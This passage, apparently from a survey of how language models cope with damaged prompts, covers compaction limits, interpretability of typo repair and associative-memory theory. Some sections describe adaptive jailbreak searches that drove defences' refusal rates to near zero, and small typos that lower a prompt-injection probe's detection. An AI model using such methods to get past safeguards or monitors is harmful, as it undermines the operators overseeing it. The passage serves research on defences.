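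These certificates cover only a detector's decision. They do not show that the main model's response is safe, or that a user who sends a damaged but legitimate prompt gets the intended answer. They also cover only substitutions, so the proof does not apply if a word is inserted or a "not" is dropped. In principle, the same calculation could certify whole responses if a reliable judge scored each one, but Chen and colleagues expect useful certificates of this kind to be hard to obtain.

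### Why surviving an attack proves less

A proof gives a lower bound on a defence's worst-case performance. Testing the defence with attacks gives an upper bound, because each successful attack demonstrates a failure, but the search may have missed other prompts that would have worked.

Chen and colleagues tested defences on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B using adaptive evaluation, in which the adversary knows the defence and optimises against it. They used an automated search that appends text to a harmful request, and directed it at the complete system, including the defence. Four of the defences were deterministic, meaning that they treat the same prompt the same way every time. These included a filter that rejects improbable-looking text and a reminder to the model to behave responsibly. For these four, the refusal rate fell to 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and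 defence, and to 2% in the other.

The same defences had looked strong against an attacker who didn't know about them. The system refused 98% of the requests when Chen and colleagues tuned the appended text against undefended Vicuna and then switched on the filter, but none when they tuned it against Vicuna and the filter together.

Three randomised defences, including SmoothLLM, still refused between 62% and 88% of requests under the adaptive attack. The other two also used a denoising model to repair each altered copy before the main model processed it. Chen and colleagues regard these figures as loose upper bounds. The attack makes small changes to a prompt and keeps those that help. If the defence alters the text differently each time, the attacker can't easily tell whether an improvement came from the change or from the random alteration. Randomness can therefore make the search fail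 even when prompts that would get past the defence still exist.

They also give a reason to think that such prompts exist, at least for detectors. The attacker may add 20 tokens, enough for an ordinary sentence that presents the whole request as harmless. Such a sentence could be expected to change a detector's decision, yet measured robustness stayed above 60%. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often the main model would give harmful help, since a sentence that gets a request past the detector might also change the model's response. The certificates don't establish this either, because they cover far fewer than 20 changes.

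Randomisation can even lower refusal rates. One attack puts sample exchanges into the prompt to encourage compliance. Vicuna refused 66% of these requests without a defence, but only 16% with random token replacement. All these percentages are based on 50 requests, and they measure harm only indirectly because refusals were identified using a fixed list of phrases.

### How much a summary has to keep

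Omission requires a different kind of proof. When the messages, files and program output from a long task exceed the model's input limit, an agent replaces them with a shorter summary or selection, which is called compaction. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) ask how long the shortened version must be for the agent to answer later questions it doesn't yet know.

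Their model covers a single compaction. The history is a set of items, such as error messages, decisions or instructions. The compaction program reads all of them and writes a message of at most B bits. A question arrives only after the message is written, and the agent has to answer it from the message alone.

They prove that the smallest workable B equals the one-way communication complexity of an older problem, in which Alice holds some data and Bob holds a question about it. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing his question, and the complexity is the length of the shortest message that lets him answer within a given error rate. The proof matches the compaction program to Alice and the later model call to Bob, and shows that the two problems are identical. Decades of results about one-way communication therefore apply to agents.

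A simple example shows why recovery has limits. Suppose a user marks each of 20 files "keep" or "delete", and the agent receives only a 19-bit message recording the marks. There are 2²⁰ possible sets of marks but only 2¹⁹ possible messages, so at least two sets must produce the same message. Those two sets differ on at least one file. If the user later asks about that file, the agent will give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them, however good the model is.

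Tirmazi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that records which outside software packages a project uses. Later, a user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. The list might contain only one package, and it could be any package, so an agent that never errs must retain the exact set the project uses. For N packages with identifiers of m bits each, that takes at least N(m − log₂ N) bits. With 1,000 packages and 64-bit identifiers, the minimum is about 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for storing every identifier in full.

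Tolerating some errors makes the summary much shorter. Suppose the agent must recognise every package it recorded but may wrongly claim to recognise a fraction ε of the others. The minimum for N recorded packages is then N log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 6.6 bits per package for a 1% error rate, however long the identifiers are. A data structure called a Bloom filter needs about 1.44 times this minimum. The saving shrinks when one question covers many packages, because each is another chance of a false match. To check a list of 10,000 packages with a 1% chance of any false match, the error rate per package has to be about one in a million, and the Bloom filter needs about 29 bits for each recorded package.

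How the agent shortens its history also matters. Some programs select items to keep and drop the rest, while others write new text. Tirmazi and colleagues construct a case in which writing new text is strictly better. The history may contain any subset of n known items, and the agent must later report exactly which ones appeared. New text can record this in n bits, one per item. A program that can only select must keep n log₂ n bits in the worst case, because it can't drop anything from a history that contains all n items. Each possible history needs a different selection, and there are exactly as many selections as histories, so one history must correspond to keeping all n items, and only the full history contains them all. With 1,024 items, new text needs 1,024 bits and selection needs up to 10,240.

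The lower bounds apply to any compaction program, however capable. They also hold for sessions with repeated compaction, since further rounds cannot restore lost information. The upper bounds are less informative about real agents, because a short enough message may exist that a language model cannot write or read. When Tirmazi and colleagues tested one commercial compaction service, the model could only guess from the summaries which web addresses it had seen, whereas a Bloom filter of the same size would have answered about a third of the questions incorrectly.

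The bounds also apply only when the agent has just the summary to work from. Many agents keep the full transcript in storage but don't consult it again. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that writing a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history for each question would cost about $13 and take at least 26 minutes with one current model. Searching the stored transcript for a particular fact could be far cheaper, and the limit would not apply to an agent that did so, because the information would survive outside the summary.

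The theorems show that a short summary can't preserve everything a user might ask about, but they don't make the loss of a short rule inevitable. "Do not delete anything until I confirm" takes up about 300 bits as plain text, a tiny part of any realistic summary. There is nearly always room for an instruction like this, so its loss is a fault in how the compaction program selects what to keep.

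## How language models repair damaged text internally

The limits on summaries hold for any model, however it works inside, so they don't show how a network uses the clues that survive in a damaged prompt. When a model's weights are public, researchers can study this by comparing its internal vectors on the clean and damaged prompts.

### Activation patching

A comparison shows where the runs differ, but not which differences affect the answer. Activation patching tests this by copying vectors from one run into the other. The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the vector at every layer and token position. The model then processes the damaged prompt, but at a chosen layer and position the researcher overwrites its vector with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual. The researcher then measures how much the logit of the correct answer has changed. (A logit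 is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability.)

Suppose a question asks which surface produces the most "haet". Replacing the vector at "haet" after the first layer with the one from the clean prompt gives the later layers almost the same input as the clean prompt would, so the correct answer's logit should rise. The same replacement near the top of the network may change nothing, because information from that position has already reached other positions. Patching therefore shows where in the network the damage still affects the answer. The method suits replaced words better than deleted ones, because both prompts need the same number of tokens for their positions to correspond.

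### Reassembling a misspelled word

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "young" is a single token but the misspelling "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". The network has to recover the original word from two unrelated pieces.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 internally recovers a word that has been split or misspelled. They took words that the model normally receives as one token and either split them into correctly spelled pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", or added a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter. At each layer, they checked which word in the model's vocabulary had the embedding closest to the vector at the last piece. Around layer 15 of 32, the closest word was the original for more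 than 80% of the split words but only about 40% of the misspelled ones. The test is strict because a vector can carry a word's meaning without lying closest to its embedding, so the model may well have recognised many of the other 60%.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to find which components join the pieces. Llama 2 assembles "poor" well from "po" and "or", but assembles "error" badly from "err" and "or". For pairs like this that share their last piece, they copied one attention output in the second layer from the successful run into the failed one, which moved the final vector 53% of the way towards the successful word. When the words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the feedforward output moved the vector 53% of the way. So attention carries information about the first piece to the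 last position, where the feedforward network combines it with the last piece. They found the same pattern in all twelve models they tested, mostly within the first third of the layers.

All the words in that experiment were spelled correctly, but where they were split still affected the model's predictions. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology", but after "advance" and "d" it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word. Typos add to this difficulty by making letters wrong or missing, which fits the lower figure for misspelled words.

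The neurons that help language models handle typos also seem to do general language processing. Tsuji and colleagues looked for a separate typo-correcting component by giving models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asking for the word ("cygnet"). They then inserted stray characters into important words ("a youneg s5wan") and identified the neurons, single units in the feedforward layers, that became more active. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, switching off the 0.5% of neurons with the strongest response cut accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, but it also cut accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%. Switching off random neurons made little difference.

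Evidence on the role of context is mixed. Tsuji and colleagues attribute the core of the repair to middle layers that draw on the wider text. *Word Form Matters* (2025) gives more weight to spelling, reporting that damage to the surrounding text had minimal impact on the reconstruction of words with scrambled letters. The two results need not conflict. A long scrambled word keeps all its letters, which usually identify it, whereas "acress" could be a misspelling of more than one common word, and only context can show which was meant.

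### From damaged words to the answer

Garg and Beck traced damage through whole prompts in two settings. In the first, they trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers and no feedforward networks, on only clean number sequences. In one type of sequence, the gap grows by one each time, as in 46, 47, 49, 52. They then replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers with zeros or other wrong values, always leaving the last one intact, and tested whether the models could predict the next number. With 10% of the numbers set to zero, the 10-layer model was right 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67% when 30% were zeros and to 23% when half were zeros.

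In the second setting, Garg and Beck tested five pretrained models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice science and commonsense questions, and on reading-comprehension questions about a short passage. They deleted words, replaced them with common words such as "the" and "of", shuffled their inner letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Deleting and replacing words did the most harm, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least.

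In the 10-layer model, patching a damaged position at the first layer changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an intact one. By layers 3 to 4 (counting from 0), patching intact positions had the larger effect, and patching damaged ones had almost none. In the last layers, nearly all the effect came from patching the final position, where the model produces its prediction. The pretrained models showed the same shift from damaged to intact positions, at a depth that varied with the task. This evidence is coarser because Garg and Beck patched only about every fifth layer and could use only prompts with replaced or misspelled words.

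Both ends of this pattern follow from the design of a transformer. Before the first attention step, the vectors at intact positions are identical in the two runs, so patching them can't change the prediction. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final position alone, so patching any other position can't change it either. The early shift in the small model is more informative, because it shows that the model passes on the information it uses from the damaged positions in the first half of its layers.

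Patching alone also can't show that the information passed between positions repairs the damage. The measure is how much the logit changes, regardless of direction. An intact position might gain influence because it has combined the surviving clues, or because the damage has spread to it.

Garg and Beck also tested whether the small model relies on particular attention heads. Each attention layer contains eight heads, which weight the earlier positions independently. In one layer at a time, Garg and Beck made all eight heads spread their attention evenly, so that they could no longer favour relevant positions. With 30% of the numbers set to zero, accuracy fell only from 67% to 65%, averaged over the ten layers. No layer seems indispensable, although a loss of 20 points in one layer and none in the others would give the same average.

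These results cover only label-preserving damage, where the clues needed for the answer survived. A long number sequence repeats its rule many times, so the remaining numbers can make up for the missing ones. In the multiple-choice tasks, the answer options stayed intact. One science question asks which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs their hands together. With half its words deleted, it read "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?", but a reader could guess the question from the options, which still listed dry palms, wet palms and palms covered with oil or lotion. The tests scored only whether answers were correct, so they give no evidence on refusals.

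### Why some repairs fail

Garg and Beck compared the model's vectors at the final position in the clean and damaged runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When the 10-layer model recovered the right number, the similarity stayed at about 0.95 in every layer. When it failed, the similarity dropped to about 0.40 by the last layer.

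The gap at the last layer is unsurprising, because the model computes its answer from that layer's vector, and a different answer requires a different vector. Earlier layers are more informative. At a fixed amount of damage, the similarity predicted success with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the layer and the kind of damage. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the pretrained models, the similarity predicted success less well, and with misspellings or irrelevant sentences it often did not distinguish successes from failures.

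Detecting damage in a prompt is much easier than predicting whether the model will answer correctly despite it. On the science questions, a simple classifier that read the pretrained models' vectors told damaged prompts from clean ones with an average AUC of at least 0.95 from the first layer on. The vectors therefore contain information about the damage, but this doesn't establish that the model uses it. A similar classifier can give some warning of failures before the model answers.

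Failed cases also responded less predictably to damage. Garg and Beck took the difference between the damaged and clean vectors at the final position and added a quarter, a half, three-quarters or all of it to the clean vector. They compared the change in the logit with a straight-line forecast from the logit's slope at the clean vector. The forecast was accurate in all cases for small steps. With the full difference added, its error was about four to eight times as large for failures as for successes, depending on the analysis.

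Failures might simply involve larger differences between the two vectors. Garg and Beck argue against this because they would expect larger differences to give a constant ratio of errors, but the ratio rose from about two at a quarter step to about four at the full step. Their expectation holds if the error follows a fixed power of the distance, such as its square. If the error grows faster than a fixed power, larger differences alone could produce a rising ratio, so they remain a possible explanation.

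In a related experiment, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, rewrote multiple-choice questions in ways meant to preserve the answer, such as recasting sentences or adding distractions. They studied the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. For Qwen3-32B, a straight-line forecast from the middle of the network predicted failures with an AUC of only 0.68. The margin by which the model had favoured the correct answer on the original question was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.87, even though it took no account of the rewriting. Combining this margin with the size of the internal difference, and with its growth over a few later layers, raised the AUC to 0.95. Many failures may therefore involve questions that the model had only just got right. Garg and Beck did not control for this margin when they compared cases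 with equal amounts of damage.

The direction of an internal correction matters as well as its size. On new questions, Hu and colleagues fixed 13 of 27 failures by shifting one attention output in the damaged run back towards its clean value. Shifts of the same size in random directions fixed none in 108 attempts. The researchers had revised this method after an earlier version showed no clear benefit, but they settled the final version before trying it on the new questions. In a follow-up, they rearranged the answer options. Of the 32 rewritten questions that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one of the four orders, and none did so in all four. Damage is therefore unlikely to push the model in one fixed direction that an engineer could subtract.

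### Random and chosen changes

If direction matters, an adversary who can calculate harmful directions should do more damage than the same number of random changes would. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Perturbations Propagate* on six small models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They picked token positions at random and ranked possible replacements using the model's gradient, which estimates how a small change in the input would affect the model's error. At each position, they tried the 50 highest-ranked replacements and kept the one that raised the error most. For comparison, they put random tokens in the same positions.

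Chosen tokens did more harm than random ones in all six models. With up to 5% of positions altered, GPT-2's generated text differed from the clean version by an average of 25% for chosen tokens and 18% for random ones. This difference is the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, as a share of the longer text's length. With up to 30% altered, it rose to 64% for chosen tokens and 57% for random ones. GPT-2's internal vectors also resembled the clean ones less with chosen tokens. Both kinds of token were placed at the same positions, so the choice of token must account for the gap. However, the models are far smaller than current assistants, and they were continuing encyclopedia text instead of following instructions.

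Comparisons between types of damage depend on the unit each rate counts. Keyboard typos at a 5% rate changed GPT-2's output by 51%, far more than random tokens at the same nominal rate. But the typo rate applies to characters, so a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one typo. Typos also change how the text splits into tokens. Chan and colleagues caution that layer-by-layer comparisons then mix real changes in the vectors with differences caused by comparing positions that no longer correspond.

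They also patched single attention heads in GPT-2. The heads that helped most when restored tended to be those that raise the output probability of the tokens they attend to. This held after accounting for each head's layer and the size of its weights, but such heads may simply be more influential in general.

### Typos that mislead a monitor

Some operators check prompts with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal vectors to estimate, for example, whether a message contains a prompt injection. A typo that barely affects the model's answer can still make the probe's estimate wrong. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, measured this effect.

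Researchers replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, using typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. In three models from different developers, the internal vector at the altered token turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The angle showed no consistent trend with depth, so the upper layers did not return the vector to its direction for the correctly spelled word. The effect on later positions fell to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. This suggests that models often recover from a typo without correcting the vector at the misspelled word.

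A probe that reads only the last token of a message is vulnerable to typos near the end. On Llama 3.1 8B, David and colleagues set such a probe's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages. The probe caught 97.4% of malicious messages before they were edited, but only 85.4% after an average of 3.3 small edits, including typos, stray capitals and changed punctuation. The detection rate of a more complex classifier reading the same position fell just as much. Probes that read several positions did better, but not against every pattern of typos.

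| What the probe reads | Detection lost to a few edits, mostly near the end | Detection lost to typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Plain average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| All tokens, averaged equally | 0.3 points | 16.8 points |
| All tokens, weighted by attention | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| All tokens, strongest signals only | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |

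Averaging dilutes damage at one position, but when half the words contain typos, an equal average includes every damaged word. Attention weighting and selecting the strongest signals can give damaged positions less weight, although they still lose almost four points.

David and colleagues also found they could keep a single-position probe by appending about 30 fixed tokens to a copy of the message and reading the vector at the end, where the effect of any typo has faded. The main model then answers the original message. After they retrained the probe for this position, it caught 98.7% of malicious messages with a few edits and 99.3% of those without edits.

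The premise that typos leave the answer unchanged is only roughly true. Another language model compared the answers to clean and damaged prompts. It judged them equivalent in 82% to 96% of cases when the prompts had few edits, depending on the model and the type of prompt, and in 50% to 76% when every second word had a typo. Unfamiliar data is a bigger weakness of these probes than typos. When David and colleagues tested the last-token probe on typo-free datasets it had not seen in training, it caught only 39% of malicious messages at the same false-alarm rate. The appended tokens raised this to 47%.

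## How far language models resemble associative memories

If language models worked like associative memories, the theory of basins and capacity would help predict which damaged prompts they can recover from. The algebraic match between attention and the softmax update can't establish on its own that language models work this way. Experiments on trained networks are better evidence, although most of these networks are far smaller or simpler than current language models.

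### Attractors without a storage rule

Hopfield set his network's weights with a formula designed to store patterns. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2019) showed that ordinary training can also produce attractors. The paper used autoencoders, networks that learn to output a copy of their input. These were overparameterised, meaning they had enough weights to copy every training example almost perfectly.

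A network that copied every possible input would reproduce its training images, but it wouldn't be an associative memory, because it would return a damaged image with the damage intact. To repair the image, the network has to bring it closer to the original when its output is repeatedly fed back in as input. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested for this using the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the input affect the output. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions. If they are all smaller than 1 in absolute value at a training image, repeated passes remove any sufficiently small error. If the largest eigenvalue is 0.9, the error eventually shrinks by about 10% per pass, so removing 90% of it takes about 22 passes.

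One ten-layer network passed this test for all 500 of its training photographs. When the researchers added random noise or coloured squares to a photograph, repeated passes through the network often restored the original, and the recovery rate stayed well above chance even with half the image corrupted. They also started the network from 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 images of pure noise, and found no attractors other than the training images. Some of their other networks did have spurious attractors.

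In a variant closer to language modelling, a network learned to output the next frame of a film instead of a copy of the current one. It stored all 389 frames of a Disney cartoon as a repeating cycle and reproduced the whole sequence when started from random noise.

These results show that training can create attractors, but they don't establish that it does so in language models. The proof for autoencoders covers training on a single example, and the experiments required training until the copying error was almost zero. A language model learns from far more text than it could reproduce with so little error.

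### Attention as one step of denoising

Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, tested whether attention can repair a damaged item using the intact items around it. Each prompt contained many clean vectors from one random source, plus another vector from that source with Gaussian noise added. A one-layer transformer had to output the clean version of the noisy vector. The source changed from prompt to prompt, so the network couldn't memorise the answers and had to infer the source's structure from the clean vectors.

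In one task, the vectors had 16 entries but all lay in a random eight-dimensional subspace. The noise had a variance of 1 per entry, so the uncorrected vectors had an expected squared error of 16. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate keeps only the part of the noisy vector that lies in the subspace and multiplies it by two-thirds, which cuts the error to about 5.3. With 500 clean vectors per prompt, the trained network reached this limit. The product of its two learned scale factors was 0.327, close to the theoretical value of one-third.

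Smart and colleagues show that the trained layer takes a single step downhill on an energy function whose stored memories are the clean vectors in the prompt. Further steps would make the answer worse, because the state would end at one of those vectors or at a spurious minimum. In the subspace task, the right answer is a new vector that shares only their structure. The associative memory model therefore describes the computation well, but the layer gets the best result by stopping before it retrieves a memory.

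Zhao (2023), in *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory*, extends the comparison to worked examples in a prompt, such as sentences with their grammatical structure marked, followed by a new sentence to analyse. On this account, the examples help by directing retrieval towards the right pattern. Zhao derives an upper limit on the retrieval error from two terms. The first is the distance between an example's pattern and the correct answer's pattern, and the second grows when competing examples match the query almost as well. An extra example can therefore help or hurt, depending on how it changes these terms.

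To apply this idea, Zhao scored each candidate example by how well a model did on other training items when given that example, then built prompts from the 20 highest-scoring examples. On biomedical articles, this raised the parsing score of Codex, an OpenAI model, from 58.4 with random examples to 63.0, and that of the model then behind ChatGPT from 57.2 to 61.7. Choosing the examples closest in meaning to the sentence being parsed gave scores of 57.4 and 57.1, slightly lower than with random examples.

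The method is useful, but it is weak evidence that models work by retrieval, because any theory in which some examples help more than others would predict the same gain. The retrieval theory is also hard to disprove, since it allows extra examples to either improve or worsen the result.

### Restoring text in diffusion models

Language diffusion models resemble Hopfield's network more closely because they revise the damaged text itself. They start with a sequence in which some or all tokens are random, then repeatedly predict the right token at each position from the whole sequence. In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) trained 162 such models with 24 million to 384 million parameters. The models learned from different shares of a standard billion-word text collection, from 0.01% to all of it.

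The researchers then took 5,000 sequences from each model's training data and 5,000 unseen ones, each 128 tokens long. They replaced some tokens at random and counted how many the model restored. Models trained on very little text restored every altered token in their training sequences but failed on unseen ones, where they often changed intact tokens too. With more training text, recovery got worse on training sequences and better on unseen ones, until the two rates met. Larger models needed more text to reach that point.

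Pham and colleagues interpret this as basins shrinking around training sequences and growing around unseen ones. They acknowledge that a high recovery rate on unseen text doesn't prove that a basin has formed there, because the model may have predicted the missing tokens from context. They count a token as recovered only if it matches the original exactly, but the replacements were usually grammatical and sensible. That isn't enough for a prompt, because a fluent replacement can change the instruction, as when "Move the meeting to Thursday" comes back as "Move the meeting to Tuesday".

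The models' uncertainty helped indicate which replacements to trust. A model usually put nearly all its probability on one token when it restored that token correctly, and spread its probability more widely across candidates when it was wrong. Pham and colleagues leave open whether these findings extend to large language models.

### Basins without an energy function

A standard language model has no known energy function. Hopfield's proof that his network always settles depends on symmetric weights, and Pham sees no reason to expect a generic feed-forward network to follow the gradient of an energy function. Without an energy function, there is no general guarantee that a damaged state will move towards a stored one.

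Pham replies that recovery requires basins, and that an energy function is only one way to get them. The thesis illustrates this with a network of on/off units in which each unit learns to predict its own value from the others. Training increases the margin, the amount by which a unit's total input favours the correct value. A unit with a large margin keeps the correct value even if some of its inputs are wrong. The weights needn't be symmetric, so the network may have no energy function.

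Pham gives an approximate rule for the size of these basins. If κ is the margin, measured on a scale where random patterns give a unit's input a variance of 1, the network should recover a pattern after random flips in a fraction of about κ²/4 of its units. For 250 units storing 130 random patterns, the largest possible margin is about 1, so the network should recover a pattern with about a quarter of its units flipped. Training for a limited time gives less than the maximum margin. In simulations with 250 units, the basins were larger than the rule gives for the margin achieved, whatever the number of patterns.

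Pham's network answers the objection that basins require an energy function, because it has basins without one. Pham points out that language models also learn by predicting tokens from other tokens. But the units in Pham's network use information from every other unit and update repeatedly, while a standard language model predicts each token only from earlier ones and never goes back to replace a damaged word in the prompt. Whether language models have basins is therefore a separate question.

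### One pass per layer

Hopfield's network updates until nothing changes, whereas a transformer applies each layer once per token, with different weights in each layer. An attractor may have little visible effect in so few steps. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave an unseen handwritten digit to one of their autoencoders, the output after one pass could look like a copy of the input, and it became one of the training images only after repeated passes. Because a transformer stops early, we can infer little about a language model's output from a theorem about where a system eventually settles. Stopping early isn't always a disadvantage, as Smart and colleagues' results show.

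A language model runs repeatedly when it generates text, but each run adds a token instead of repairing the earlier ones. A mistake then becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Suppose a customer asks to confirm a booking, and a transcription error leads the model to begin, "Here is your cancellation letter". The model then chooses its next tokens based partly on its own text, which supports the wrong reading. Hopfield's network can also settle on a wrong answer, but its energy never rises as it updates, and nothing comparable limits how far generated text can drift.

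The same feedback can also help if a model begins by restating a garbled request correctly, because its later tokens can draw on the clean version. Whether the feedback helps or hurts depends on the first few tokens, so repeated generation doesn't reliably return a model to the intended answer.

### Deleted and unfamiliar instructions

Zhao describes a prompt as a cue to knowledge stored during pretraining, but in Zhao's equations the update averages patterns from the prompt itself, as in Ramsauer and colleagues' comparison. Attention therefore cannot retrieve an instruction that has been deleted from the prompt.

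The total of the attention weights also gives no sign that an instruction is missing, because softmax makes them add up to 1 whatever the prompt contains. Suppose a rule in the prompt has a similarity score of 3 and two other passages have scores of 1. The rule gets about 79% of the attention and the other passages about 11% each. If the rule is lost, the other two get 50% each. The model's learned parameters cannot replace the rule if it existed only in the prompt.

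New requests pose a different problem, because a classical memory returns something it has stored. In an extreme case, Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave a network 40,000 unseen photographs, and it eventually replaced each one with a photograph from its training set. An assistant that worked this way would turn an unusual request into the closest familiar one.

Recall can also be very accurate without extending to new situations. In *Predictive Associative Memory*, Dury (2026) trained a network to recall states that had occurred close together in a synthetic stream of experience. Its first choice was correct 97% of the time, but it recalled associations only from viewpoints it had encountered before.

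Smart and colleagues' one-step denoiser and diffusion models trained on large amounts of text both handle new material better. This weakens the objection that an associative memory can only repeat what it has stored. But it also changes what the comparison means, because these systems recover new items by using patterns shared across many examples. The classical capacity formulas count separate stored items, so they are of little use for estimating how many requests a model can handle.

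### The wrong basin

Even a perfect attractor network can return the wrong memory. In two of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' examples, a network given a heavily damaged photograph returned a different training image with similar content. In a two-dimensional network that they mapped in full, the boundaries between basins didn't follow ordinary distance, so the network didn't always return the closest memory.

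Losing a small part of a prompt can change the request completely. If "How do I kill a Python process?" loses its last word, it looks like a question about killing a snake. The model might settle on this sensible but unintended reading and answer confidently. The mathematics also doesn't make safe behaviour more stable than unsafe behaviour. A model could have one basin around refusing a harmful request and another around complying with it, and damage to the prompt might move the model from one to the other.

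An adversary can choose flips that all push a unit's input in the same direction. In the example with 250 units and a margin of 1, it takes about 62 random flips to produce noise as large as the margin, because many of their effects cancel out. If all the connections are equally strong, eight chosen flips are enough to reverse the input to one unit. The other units might later correct that one, so eight flips don't necessarily destroy the memory. But a basin that withstands a lot of random damage may still have a nearby edge in some directions.

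In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017), Krotov and Hopfield used images of handwritten digits to test whether steeper energy functions reduce this weakness. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) reports that networks with low exponents had the same problem as ordinary deep networks. Researchers could construct speckled, random-looking images that the networks classified with great confidence.

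Dehghani explains that the exponent could matter because it affects how many stored patterns contribute to a classification. With a low exponent, many do, each acting like a partial feature, so an image can gain support from all of them without resembling any digit. With a high exponent, the closest stored pattern dominates, and an image needs to resemble it to reach a low energy. Dehghani warns that the robustness of high-exponent networks doesn't automatically carry over to other networks with similarly steep functions.

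The softmax function in attention uses an exponential, which eventually grows faster than any fixed power. The character strings in Robey and colleagues' tests still jailbroke language models, so steep attention inside a network evidently doesn't protect the behaviour of the whole network.

### A claim about basins in language models

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, apply the idea directly to language models' activations, the vectors computed at each layer. They propose that a model hallucinates (gives a fluent but false answer) when its vector falls into a region, or basin, where the prompt no longer influences the output. They define the basin at each layer as a ball centred on the average of the vectors from 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as "The" or "Hello".

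If such basins exist, they could cause some failures on damaged prompts instead of helping the model recover. Losing most of the informative words might move the vector towards the model's default state, and the model would then produce a plausible answer unrelated to the request.

Cherukuri and Varshney prove that a vector that enters the ball stays trapped if every layer in a block shrinks its distance from the centre. If each layer shrank the distance by 20%, about 11% of it would remain after ten layers. The proof is straightforward, but it assumes the shrinkage, which is what needs to be shown. Part of their argument for this assumption is that the Jacobian's eigenvalues are smaller than 1. That condition works for Radhakrishnan and colleagues' autoencoders because the same network processes its output repeatedly. When each layer acts only once, a matrix with small eigenvalues can still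 increase a distance. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues, yet it turns (0, 1) into (2, 0), which is twice as long.

They also intervened in several open models. Pushing the vectors of factual answers towards the proposed basin made hallucination more likely, which they take as direct evidence of an attractor. The result suggests that the direction affects accuracy, but the region is an attractor only if vectors displaced from it return. Many directions in a network can change its output without any such pull. Their results also vary by task. Hallucinated and factual answers could separate fairly clearly on questions with a single right answer, but they often overlapped in summarising and on questions about common misconceptions.

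### How to look for a basin around safe behaviour

High refusal rates on damaged prompts are not enough to show that a model has a basin around safe behaviour. The model may refuse because it can't interpret the request, or because the damage barely moved its internal state. To demonstrate a basin, researchers would have to displace the state by a known amount and check whether it returns.

One version of the test would use harmful requests that the model should decline and ordinary requests that it should answer. Without the ordinary requests, a model that refused everything would seem to have a very large safe basin. The researchers would save the vectors from each clean run, shift them by a fixed distance at one layer, and run the remaining layers. If the shifted vectors were in a basin, their distance from the clean run would shrink in later layers and the model would still give the intended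 response. Vectors from requests that call for different behaviour would also have to stay apart, because a network that discarded its input would shrink every distance.

The shifts should include random directions and the directions that an adaptive search finds most harmful. The shortest shift that changes the behaviour is an upper limit on the basin's radius, but guaranteeing a radius would require a bound on how much the layers can stretch any displacement within that radius.

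The test could miss some forms of recovery. In David and colleagues' experiments, the vector at a mistyped word didn't return to its original direction in later layers, but the model often still gave an equivalent answer. Researchers would therefore need to track both the damaged position and the positions that determine the response.

A second version would test whether the model returns to the intended behaviour during a conversation. The researchers would replace one of the model's replies with an unsafe one, continue with neutral messages, and measure how often the model recovers. This is closer to an attractor in Hopfield's sense, because the same model repeatedly processes a history that includes its own output. They would have to vary the severity of the inserted reply to find the point at which the model no longer recovers, and compare the results with conversations that had no such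 reply.

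## What noise and disguise do to accuracy and refusals

Researchers can also study recovery without looking inside a model. They damage a set of prompts and count how often the model still answers correctly or declines a harmful request. In the experiments that follow, the content of each request is still present but is harder to read. (When a piece is missing altogether, the model may have to ask for it, which is a separate problem.)

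### Errors in translation instructions

Users often paste a clean document under a hastily typed instruction. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) reproduced this situation in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* They introduced seven types of error into the instructions of four prompts from a 2024 translation competition, but left the source text and the names of the two languages intact. Six models, all now well behind the best, then translated 500 passages for each of three language pairs. Two were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the others were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

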